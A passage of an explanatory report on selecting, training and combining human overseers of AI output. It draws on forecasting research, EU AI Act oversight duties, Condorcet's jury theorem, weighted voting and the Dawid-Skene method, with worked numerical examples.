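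Hiding information from judges also creates only one kind of ignorance. The judges in the 2023 experiment knew they had not seen the evidence. Someone who judges a debate on medicine or politics often starts with an opinion, which may be wrong, and a dishonest debater can appeal to it. To find out which judges benefit from a debate, researchers would need to record each judge's beliefs beforehand and measure each judge's accuracy with and without one.

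Measuring how much debates improve one judge's accuracy takes a lot of reading. If a judge answers 40 questions alone and another 40 after a debate, the measured gain has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the average gain in the 2026 experiment. Reducing the error to five points would take 200 questions without a debate and 200 with one. At 20 minutes per debate, each judge would spend about 67 hours just on the debates.

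## Can good overseers be identified or trained in advance?

Measuring one judge properly can take hundreds of cases, so organisations usually hire on quicker evidence, such as a degree, years in the job or a confident manner. Forecasting researchers have tested which quick signs reliably indicate skill, because they can check later who was right. There is much less evidence about people who check AI systems.

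### Signs of skill compared

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed 16 papers on what predicts forecasting accuracy. They also analysed 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked whether a trait measured on one half predicted accuracy on the other. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a set of reasoning tests and asked them to forecast 36 figures that change over time.

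The table shows correlations with accuracy. Where it names no source, the figure comes from Atanasov and Himmelstein.

| Sign of skill | Correlation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Rank in the previous season | 0.37 to 0.44 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Small updates | 0.45 | Geopolitical forecasts |
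| Frequent updates | 0.32 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Reasoning tests | 0.67 | Forecasts of changing figures (Merkle and colleagues) |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Advanced degree | about 0 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | Geopolitical forecasts |
| Citation record | 0 to 0.15 | Life-science forecasts |
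| Test set with 15 hard cancers | 0.46 | Catch rate in real screening (Miglioretti and colleagues) |
| Months of experience | about 0 | Cancers found per 1,000 women (Duijm and colleagues) |

Past accuracy is the best guide to future accuracy, but it becomes less useful with time. Accuracy correlates at 0.74 between two halves of the same record but only about 0.4 between one season and the next.

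Credentials and self-rated expertise were poor predictors of skill. Forecasters rated their own expertise very consistently (a reliability of 0.97), but these ratings were unrelated to their accuracy. Physicians who worked on a clinical trial were no better at predicting its results than outside observers. In the bail study, neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were in the high-skill group.

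These findings don't show that expertise is worthless, because most of these people had already met a minimum standard. The forecasters needed a university degree to enter, and the Dutch radiologists had all spent at least three years in screening. A correlation near zero within such a group shows only that more of the same credential doesn't help. The experts in the meiosis example lacked knowledge of biology that no amount of general reasoning ability would have replaced.

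Forecasters' behaviour predicted their accuracy better than what they said about themselves. Accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and in small steps, while scores on an open-mindedness questionnaire had a correlation of only about 0.10 with accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that questionnaires become less useful as people learn which answers look good. Behaviour could also become a less useful predictor if an organisation rewarded it, since anyone can make many small updates. These findings are correlations, so telling an inaccurate forecaster to update in smaller steps might not improve their accuracy.

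Suppose the company with 200 reviewers, whose true catch rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, tests a large group of similar applicants and hires the top-scoring 10%. If test scores have a correlation of 0.67 with true catch rates, the people it hires will average about 72%. With a correlation of 0.27 they will average about 65%, and with 0.10 about 62%. Even a mediocre test is therefore worth using if it is cheap, but the company would still have to measure the catch rates of the people it hired.

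### How much a short reasoning test can do

In their pilot study of 170 people, Merkle and colleagues found that a simple average of all the test scores had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. The full battery took about 103 minutes. A selection of the most informative tests took 17 minutes and had a correlation of 0.61. Adding two longer tests raised the correlation to 0.67 and the total time to 38 minutes.

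One of the best tests, which takes two or three minutes, measures denominator neglect. People who make this mistake think a 9-in-100 chance is better than a 1-in-10 chance because nine is more than one. Another good test, the cognitive reflection test, uses questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive version, which picks each person's next test based on their scores so far. Most people would have taken the tests in much the same order, so a fixed order would probably work nearly as well. Almost all the tests revealed more about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so they are better suited to screening out people likely to do badly than to picking the best of a good group.

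Reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at 0.67 in Merkle and colleagues' study but only 0.27 in the Good Judgment Project, and the reason is not obvious. The project's forecasters were more alike, which lowers correlations. But to explain the whole difference, their reasoning ability would have to vary less than a third as much as that of Merkle and colleagues' participants, which is about the spread within the top 1% of a bell curve. The project was not nearly so selective. The type of question probably mattered too. Merkle and colleagues asked for numerical forecasts in a single survey, while the Good Judgment Project let people revise their answers for months, which also rewards diligence. The lower figure may be the better guide for jobs in which people have to keep paying attention.

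*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on the test explain 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87), and the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. A post in the newsletter Telling the Future, *the forecasting proficiency test*, describes an earlier version in which the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance. The forecasting questions added a good deal to that, but took a month or more to resolve. These questions are a work sample, as are the seeded errors in a reviewer's test.

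Two thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on this test, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would miss the other third. If 2% of applicants were as good as superforecasters, they would make up about 5% of that top quarter. The test is an efficient first filter, but the organisation would still need a longer record of applicants' performance to find the best people.

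Reading medical images also depends on visual ability. Psychologists can measure it with pictures of computer-generated objects that nobody has seen before. Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2018) found that both this ability and general reasoning ability were related to how well people detected nodules in chest X-rays. A hospital could use such a test before it spends years training someone. The test would be little help in choosing people to review code or legal advice, and even for X-rays it does not show who would notice an AI system's mistakes.

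### What confidence is good for

The forecasters' self-ratings show that people's general confidence in their own ability is a poor guide to who is accurate. A judge's certainty about a particular verdict is more useful, because on many tasks with two possible answers, people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong (Koriat, 2015).

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) combined the answers of pairs of people who never spoke to each other by taking the more confident person's answer to each question. The combined answers were generally more accurate than the better individual's, but they were less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how widely other people share an answer, whether or not it is correct. If a persuasive AI mistake fools most reviewers, they will probably also feel confident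 in their judgment.

Confidence on a few practice questions is also an unreliable basis for choosing people. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance in test questions?* tested simulated groups of the people who had been most confident in practice. These groups generally did best on new questions too. But when people were selected on only one practice question, the groups' accuracy dropped considerably on new questions. Selection worked better with five or ten practice questions.

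### Finding good judges without an answer key

Even when nobody knows the right answers, an organisation can see which judges agree with each other. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, found that judges who agree more with others tend to be more accurate in breast and skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and a quiz. The rank correlations between agreement and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.84. According to TherapyToronto's *Study looks at who makes the most accurate decisions in expert groups?*, the data included 40 Italian dermatologists, 90 forecasters, and 100 people who had to say which of two American cities was larger.

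Kurvers and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, and a simple version of it is easy to derive. Suppose that each case has two possible verdicts, that judge 1 is right with probability p₁ and judge 2 with probability p₂, and that they make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) = 0.5 + 2 × (p₁ − 0.5) × (p₂ − 0.5)

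To get judge 1's average agreement with a whole panel, replace p₂ with the panel's average accuracy. If the panel is right 70% of the time, this gives

agreement = 0.5 + 0.4 × (p₁ − 0.5)

If judges answer two-choice questions, make errors independently, and the others on a panel are right 70% of the time on average, a judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with the others on 66% of cases, one who is right 70% of the time on 58%, and one who guesses on 50%. Ranking the judges by agreement therefore ranks them by accuracy without using an answer key. The differences in agreement are smaller than the differences in accuracy, so chance can easily hide them in a small panel.

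If the panel is right only 30% of the time, the 0.4 becomes −0.4 and the ranking reverses. The best judge then agrees with the others on 34% of cases, while a judge who guesses still agrees on 50%. The organisation can't tell from the verdicts whether the panel is mostly right or mostly wrong, because reversing every verdict would leave every agreement rate unchanged. For example, judges who are all right 70% of the time agree with each other on 58% of cases, and so do judges who are all right 30% of the time.

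Agreement can also mislead when judges are right on most cases but share a blind spot. Suppose a typical reviewer correctly judges 80% of 80 ordinary outputs but only 10% of 20 outputs that contain a persuasive mistake by an AI system, for a total of 66 out of 100. An exceptional reviewer does no better on the ordinary outputs but correctly judges 90% of those with persuasive mistakes, for a total of 82. If reviewers err independently within each type of output, two typical reviewers will agree on about 71 outputs, while the exceptional reviewer will agree with a typical one on only about 58. Selecting reviewers by agreement would therefore exclude the reviewer who is best at catching the AI's persuasive mistakes.

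Agreement between reviewers can also mislead when errors are rare. Reviewer A in the first section caught 80% of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and flagged 10% of the sound outputs. Two independent reviewers with this record would agree on about 81% of outputs, but someone who approved everything without reading would agree with each of them on 86.5%. The organisation can guard against this by measuring agreement separately on outputs that most other reviewers flagged and on those that most approved. Someone who approved everything would then score zero on the flagged outputs.

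If researchers measure agreement between judges on the same cases as accuracy, as Kurvers and colleagues did for their correlations, agreement will seem to predict accuracy better than it does. A judge who is right by luck on some cases will also agree with other good judges on them. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a test with 175 forecasters and 11 events. A forecaster's closeness to the crowd had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy on the same events but only about 0.44 with accuracy on different ones. In the Good Judgment data, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

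Despite these problems, agreement is useful for a first look at a large group of reviewers. Those who agree with hardly anyone are worth examining, since most will be careless or confused and a few may know something the rest do not. Testing them on a few cases with known answers, including some that usually fool people, would help to tell the two kinds apart.

### Does skill carry over to other tasks?

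An organisation can rarely test people on the exact errors they will later face, so it needs skill on one kind of question to carry over to others. Tetlock's early research on political experts suggests that it partly does. Experts who gave realistic probabilities in their own specialty also tended to give them outside it (a correlation of 0.39). The correlation for telling likely events from unlikely ones was 0.31. Measurement error will have lowered both figures, but they are low enough that someone can easily be good in one field and mediocre in another.

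*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether superforecasters were also better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates at laboratory reasoning tasks, using two surveys of roughly 340 people each. In one task, a patient has an 80% chance of having an invented disease called globoma, and otherwise has one of two other diseases. A doctor can order a scan before treating the most likely disease. The scan is a waste of time because globoma will remain the most likely disease whatever the result, but many people want it anyway. Other tasks tested whether people used Bayes' rule correctly, or whether they read the word "likely" the same way in different contexts.

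Superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better on every standard. This is evidence for a general ability, but the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters in this comparison had worked alone without training. Superforecasters may have learned some of what set them apart. The tasks were also all about probability and consistency, which are close to forecasting, and none required people to find a mistake in a long argument.

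Forecasts of AI progress are a harder test. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall, but they differed on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% chance, while subject experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad question, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

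Superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This tendency makes forecasts more accurate when change is slow, as it is on most questions, but less accurate when change is fast. In the same tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks to humanity, so neither side of that debate had a clearly better short-term record.

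In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

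Todd's questions all depend on how fast AI is improving, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have got most of them wrong. The errors are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than the same number of errors on unrelated questions would be. But they do show that someone with an excellent record on geopolitical questions can still be an unreliable judge of AI. An organisation that needs people to assess what AI systems can do should test them on recent questions about AI.

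Skill at working with AI may also differ from skill at working alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data on 667 people, estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI system, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at taking someone else's perspective did better with the AI, but not on their own. This fits the finding that radiologists' unaided accuracy did not predict how much they would gain from AI help. However, Riedl and Weidmann studied people who used AI to solve problems, and someone good at getting useful answers from a chatbot could still be bad at noticing when it is wrong.

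### What training achieves

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project. Its course covered probabilistic reasoning, common biases and the "outside view" (starting from how often similar events have happened before). *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of tests, in which the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. That is a large gain for a course that takes less than an hour, but it would close only an eighth to a fifth of the gap between untrained people working alone and superforecasters in the middle weeks of a question.

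In a later tournament, forecasters could choose whether to take a course. The average person who completed it was more accurate than about two thirds of those who did not. The researchers argue from further experiments that the course caused most of this difference, but people who finish optional training are probably more diligent to begin with. An employer who makes the course compulsory should expect a smaller effect.

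Practice helps most when people find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues point to weather forecasters, bridge players and bookmakers, who get such feedback and give realistic probabilities in their own fields. Parole officers and court judges get much less of it, and researchers have found their predictions inaccurate. Image readers are somewhere in between. A mammogram reader may wait years to learn about a missed cancer, which is one reason for schemes such as PERFORMS. The feedback has to cover both missed cancers and false alarms, or readers may just change their threshold for recalling women.

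There is much less evidence about practice at checking AI output. Using AI a lot is not enough, as most of Russell and colleagues' recruits showed. They had probably read a lot of AI text, but in everyday use nobody tells readers which texts came from a machine. An overseer who approves an output and never hears about it again lacks feedback in the same way.

A company could test whether its own course works by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to take it and then giving everyone 40 new seeded errors. Reviewers' scores on such a test have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, so the company would need about 98 people in each group, or nearly all of its 200 reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in the catch rate. If everyone also took a 40-error test beforehand, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63, about 60 in each group would be enough.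 The test should include sound outputs, to reveal any increase in false alarms, and types of error that the course did not cover, to check whether reviewers had only memorised the examples.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

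Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two such people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

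These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch, how many practice cases they must complete or what qualification they need, and neither requires deployers to measure whether their overseers detect errors. What counts as "necessary" depends on the system and its use, which is reasonable for a law that covers everything from hiring to border control. But this leaves deployers free to rely on job titles, years of experience and certificates of attendance, and the forecasting research gives them little reason to trust any of these. A deployer that wanted better evidence could test its overseers on real outputs with known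 errors and keep the results.

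## When does choosing or weighting the best judges beat a simple vote?

An organisation that has tested its overseers could let the best one decide alone, give the better ones more influence, or ignore the test scores and count votes. If the overseers make their errors independently and the organisation knows exactly how accurate each one is, a formula gives the best choice. In practice overseers share errors and the scores are partly luck, and both make a simple vote harder to beat.

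### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the case for counting votes in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability, p, and their errors are independent, so knowing that one member is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. If p is above 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below 50%, the majority becomes less and less likely to be right. (The theorem is about odd-sized groups, which can't tie.)

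The majority of five judges is right if three, four or five of them are. For judges who are each right 70% of the time, that gives

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

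A simple vote among five judges who are each right 70% of the time is therefore more accurate than one judge who is right 80% of the time, but less accurate than one at 85%. Beating the 85% judge takes seven such judges, and matching one at 90% takes nine. If the voters are right only 60% of the time, matching the 90% judge takes about 40 of them. So even under ideal conditions, replacing one very good reviewer with a vote can require many weaker reviewers.

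### The best weights for independent judges

If judges differ in accuracy and the organisation knows by how much, it can do better than count heads. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability. When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each judge's weight is

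weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from how evidence combines. A judge who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to give a particular answer when it is correct as when it is wrong, so that judge's vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer by nine. The factors from independent votes multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

Take a panel with accuracies of 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%.

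| Judge's accuracy | A vote multiplies the odds by | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 60% (three judges) | 1.5 each | 0.41 each |

If the other four judges all disagree with the best one, their votes multiply the odds in favor of their answer by 2.33 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 7.9, which is less than the factor of nine from the best judge's vote. The best rule is therefore to let the best judge decide, which gives an accuracy of 90%, compared with 81.6% for a simple majority of the five. With a fourth 60% judge on the panel, the other five could overrule the best judge if they all disagreed with that judge, but this would raise the panel's accuracy only to 90.2%.

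Weaker judges can be more useful when there are two strong ones, because they can decide when the strong judges disagree. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) gives the example of a panel with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. One of the best judges alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong judges when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. With only two judges, nobody can break a tie, so the best weighted vote follows the better judge, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out.

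A small change in one judge's accuracy can change which voting rule is best. With three judges at 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to follow the third judge alone. If the first improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes best. Shapley and Grofman note that the other two judges' weights stay the same, because each weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy. The best rule changes because the first two judges can now outweigh the third together.

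When reviewers check mostly sound outputs, their flags and approvals need separate weights, which a single accuracy figure can't provide. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by the reviewer's catch rate divided by their false-alarm rate. In the first section's example, reviewer A caught 80% of errors with 10% false alarms, so A's flag multiplies the odds by eight. B's flag (80% and 40%) only doubles them, while C's flag (60% and 3%) multiplies them by 20. C's flag should therefore count for more than A's, but C's approval should count for less because C misses more errors.

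If 5% of outputs contain an error, an output that A flags has a 30% chance of being faulty before anyone else reviews it. If C independently flags it too, the chance rises to 89%. If C approves it, the chance falls to 15%, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

### When the weights come from a short test

Weighting votes by skill requires estimating each judge's accuracy, and errors in those estimates can make a weighted vote worse than a simple one. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. A company tests them on ten cases each, and they score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Luck alone would typically produce about that much spread.

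If the company takes the scores at face value and applies the log formula, the top scorer will decide every case unless the next three all disagree with that judge. The panel will then be right 78.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a simple majority. From the scores, however, the company will calculate that its panel is right 91% of the time.

Shrinkage, which pulls measured scores towards the average, prevents this. The spread of these scores is barely larger than luck would produce, so their reliability is below 0.2, and the shrunken estimates run only from about 67% to 73%. With weights based on these estimates, any three of the five judges outweigh the other two, so the weighted vote always gives the same result as a simple majority.

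*Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for using such estimates. It defines an estimate as unbiased if the judges who receive it are that accurate on average. Raw scores are biased in this sense, since top scorers are on average less accurate than their scores. Bai and colleagues prove that with unbiased estimates, a weighted vote is on average exactly as accurate as the organisation expects. They also show that it is less accurate than a vote weighted with perfect knowledge of the judges, but that the loss is limited and usually small. In a numerical example with four judges, they found that overrating a judge tended to do more harm than underrating one, probably because an overrated judge can decide cases that the others would have got right.

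In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) simulated panels of five judges to see how much testing the log formula needs. They compared it with a more cautious rule that sets the weight at the judge's score minus 50%. A judge with a perfect score gets an infinite weight under the log formula but only 0.5 under the cautious rule. When they chose the judges' accuracies to maximize the difference between the two rules, the log formula began to outperform the cautious one after about 13 test cases per judge. When they drew accuracies at random from 0% to 100%, this took about 60 per judge. Real reviewers are much more alike than that, so distinguishing between them probably takes more test cases.

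Berend and Kontorovich's third rule adds imaginary answers to each judge's record before applying the log formula. In the simulation with random accuracies, adding one right and one wrong answer beat both other rules at every test length. But the best number to add depends on how much the judges' true accuracies differ. For the five equally good judges above, adding one of each would not be enough, and the top scorer would keep the same excessive influence.

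### Errors that judges share

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that can affect several judges at once, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot stops one judge from influencing another, but it doesn't remove these shared causes.

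Suppose four in five AI outputs are ordinary, and each judge is correct on 85% of them. The rest are misleading, and each judge is correct on only 10% of those. Each judge is then correct 70% of the time overall, as before. Within each type of output, the judges' errors are independent.

The majority of five judges is right 97% of the time on ordinary outputs but less than 1% of the time on misleading ones. Overall, it is right 78% of the time, compared with the 83.7% that Condorcet's formula predicts. Adding more judges can raise this only to 80%, because a large crowd will be right about all the ordinary outputs and wrong about all the misleading ones. One person who is right 85% of the time is therefore more accurate than a majority vote of any number of these judges.

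The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence. Across all cases, most judges are right more often than wrong, but their errors are correlated. Within one narrow type of case, their errors may be independent, but on some types most judges will usually be wrong.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra judges. Suppose n judges give numerical ratings, each rating has an error with the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n times the variance for one judge. With independent judges, it would be 1 / n times. The panel is therefore as good as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

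effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.2 independent ones, and even a million would count as no more than 2.5. The formula is exact only for averages of ratings, but it is reasonable to expect correlated errors to limit the benefit of adding voters too. In the example with misleading outputs, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.43.

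The formula also assumes that the crowd is right on average. If everyone errs in the same direction, averaging does not help. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes a large audience whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324. The same method gave 19.5 for the number of Roman emperors, when the answer was 134. Stafford suggests that people relied on the emperors they could remember. Someone in the audience probably knew better, but their guess had little effect on the average.

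Organisations can reduce the damage if they know which judges think alike. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing judges into blocs, letting each bloc reach a verdict, and weighting each bloc as if it were one judge. Suppose three of five reviewers took the same course and now always agree, and that everyone is right 70% of the time. In a simple vote, the three always win, so the panel is right only 70% of the time. If they share one vote, the panel has three independent votes and is right 78.4% of the time. Community Notes applies a related idea by requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree. Panels of AI judges can also include judges that think alike.

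The five expert readers of AI-written articles relied on different clues, and their errors seem to have been nearly independent. A panel whose members look for different things will often be more accurate than a larger panel whose members all had the same training.

### Estimating skill and answers together

The log formula requires each judge's accuracy, and measuring that normally requires an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates both the accuracies and the answers from the judges' verdicts alone. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses them to estimate each judge's accuracy, and then uses those accuracies to improve the answers. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

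Suppose five reviewers, G, H, J, K and L, check ten AI outputs.

| Output | G | H | J | K | L | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | flag | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| 2 | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | flag | flag | pass | flag | flag | flag |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass |
| 5 | flag | flag | flag | pass | flag | flag |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass |
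| 7 | flag | flag | flag | flag | pass | flag |
| 8 | pass | pass | pass | pass | flag | pass |
| 9 | flag | flag | flag | flag | pass | flag |
| 10 | flag | flag | pass | pass | pass | pass |

This version gives each reviewer a single accuracy and assumes that errors and sound outputs are equally likely, to keep the arithmetic short. The full method estimates how often each reviewer catches errors, how often each raises false alarms, and how common errors are.

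- **Start.** Take the majority's verdict as the answer to each output. G and H match it on nine outputs out of ten, and J, K and L on seven.
- **First update of the answers.** At 90% accuracy, G's and H's votes each multiply the odds by 9. At 70%, the votes of J, K and L each multiply them by 2.33. On output 10, that makes 81 for flagging against 12.7 for passing, so the output now has an 86% chance of containing an error. On the other nine outputs, the majority's answer is more than 99% certain.
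- **Second estimate of accuracy.** Compare each reviewer with these probabilities instead of the majority's verdicts. G and H rise to 98%, because they were probably right about output 10. J, K and L fall to 61%.
- **Second update of the answers.** With the new accuracies, the chance that output 10 contains an error exceeds 99%.

After a few more rounds, G and H are at 100% and the others at 60%. The method's result now goes against a three-to-two majority, even though nobody supplied a correct answer. This is sensible if J, K and L each make scattered mistakes and G and H agree because they are both careful.

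But G and H may instead agree because both learned an outdated policy from the same trainer. Their verdicts could then look exactly as they do in the table, and the method would still rate both judges as perfect and give high confidence to their shared mistake. The method treats errors as independent given the right answer, which leaves accuracy as the only plausible explanation for such close agreement.

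A mistake shared by the majority is even harder to correct. Suppose five reviewers judge ten outputs, two of which contain a persuasive mistake. Four reviewers miss both mistakes, the fifth catches them, and all five are right about the other eight outputs. Scored against the majority's verdicts, the four look 100% accurate and the fifth 80%, although the true figures are the reverse. Each update then gives the four more influence, so the two wrong answers never change and the method's confidence in them grows.

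The organisation can correct these estimates by inserting a few outputs of the persuasive kind whose correct answers it knows, and keeping those answers fixed throughout the calculation. The fifth reviewer's estimated accuracy will then rise and the others' will fall. This works only if the organisation knows what kind of mistake fools its reviewers. Without these known answers, the method is safest for tasks where errors are mostly slips of attention, which different reviewers tend to make on different outputs.

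### Small selected crowds

Choosing a few good judges and giving them equal weights is a compromise between trusting the best one and asking everyone. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed it in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). Using simulations and 90 existing data sets, they found that the average of five judges with good records was accurate in a wide range of settings.

*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, from the Fuqua School of Business, takes one of its data sets from a survey in which professional economists forecast inflation, unemployment and other figures. It ranks the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd, and adding more economists to the ten made it less accurate. Five quarters is a very short record, so some of the ten must have been lucky.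 But each lucky economist's forecast makes up only a tenth of the group's average, whereas an organisation that follows its single top scorer relies entirely on that person's record.

The first few extra judges also contribute most. Soll asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. The answer is $69. One randomly chosen person misses it by $45 on average, while the average of two people's guesses misses by $35 and the average of three by $30. Going from ten people to 50 helps only as much as going from one to two. A small crowd of the best judges therefore keeps much of the benefit of averaging while leaving out the weakest.

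*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared elite forecasters with larger crowds that used the same forecasting systems and found that elite crowds had a large and robust benefit. But finding those forecasters had taken several years, and working in elite teams may also have improved their forecasts.

### Contribution weights

A judge's own record may not be the best guide to how much that judge adds to a group. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) proposes measuring a judge's contribution by calculating the crowd's score on each question with and without that judge, then averaging the difference over the questions the judge answered. By this measure, a judge contributes a lot by being right when most people are wrong, but almost nothing by being right when everyone else is.

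They tested this on volunteers who forecast 104 events on a public website. Scores run from 0 to 100, and giving every event a 50% chance earns 75. These are the mean scores for the 420 people who answered at least ten questions.

| How the forecasts were combined | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 83.73 |
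| Top 220 by own record, weighted by that record | 80.07 |
| Everyone, weighted by own record | 77.35 |

About 60% of the gain came from leaving out people whose forecasts made the crowd worse, and the rest from weighting those who remained. Weighting people by their own records did worse than ignoring the records. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, so their own scores do little to distinguish them. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so a good record could mean that someone had picked easy questions. Contribution scores avoid much of that problem because they compare a judge with others on the same question. The economists were all forecasting the same figures, which may be why records of past accuracy worked for them.

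In this comparison, the weights for each event came from all the other events, including later ones that a real forecaster could not have known about. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new events, with weights based only on questions that had already resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90. They did worse on economic events, but there were only 16 of those.

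Professional forecasts for the European economy gave a more mixed result. On inflation, the whole crowd scored 57.86 with equal weights and 60.97 with contribution weights, while the six best contributors scored 62.57 with equal weights. Budescu and Chen tried many group sizes on the same data and six did best, so a new group of six would probably score somewhat lower. With fewer than three contributors, the score fell below that of the whole crowd. On economic growth, no method did as well as giving every outcome the same probability, apparently because even the best forecasters had little knowledge that weighting could bring out.

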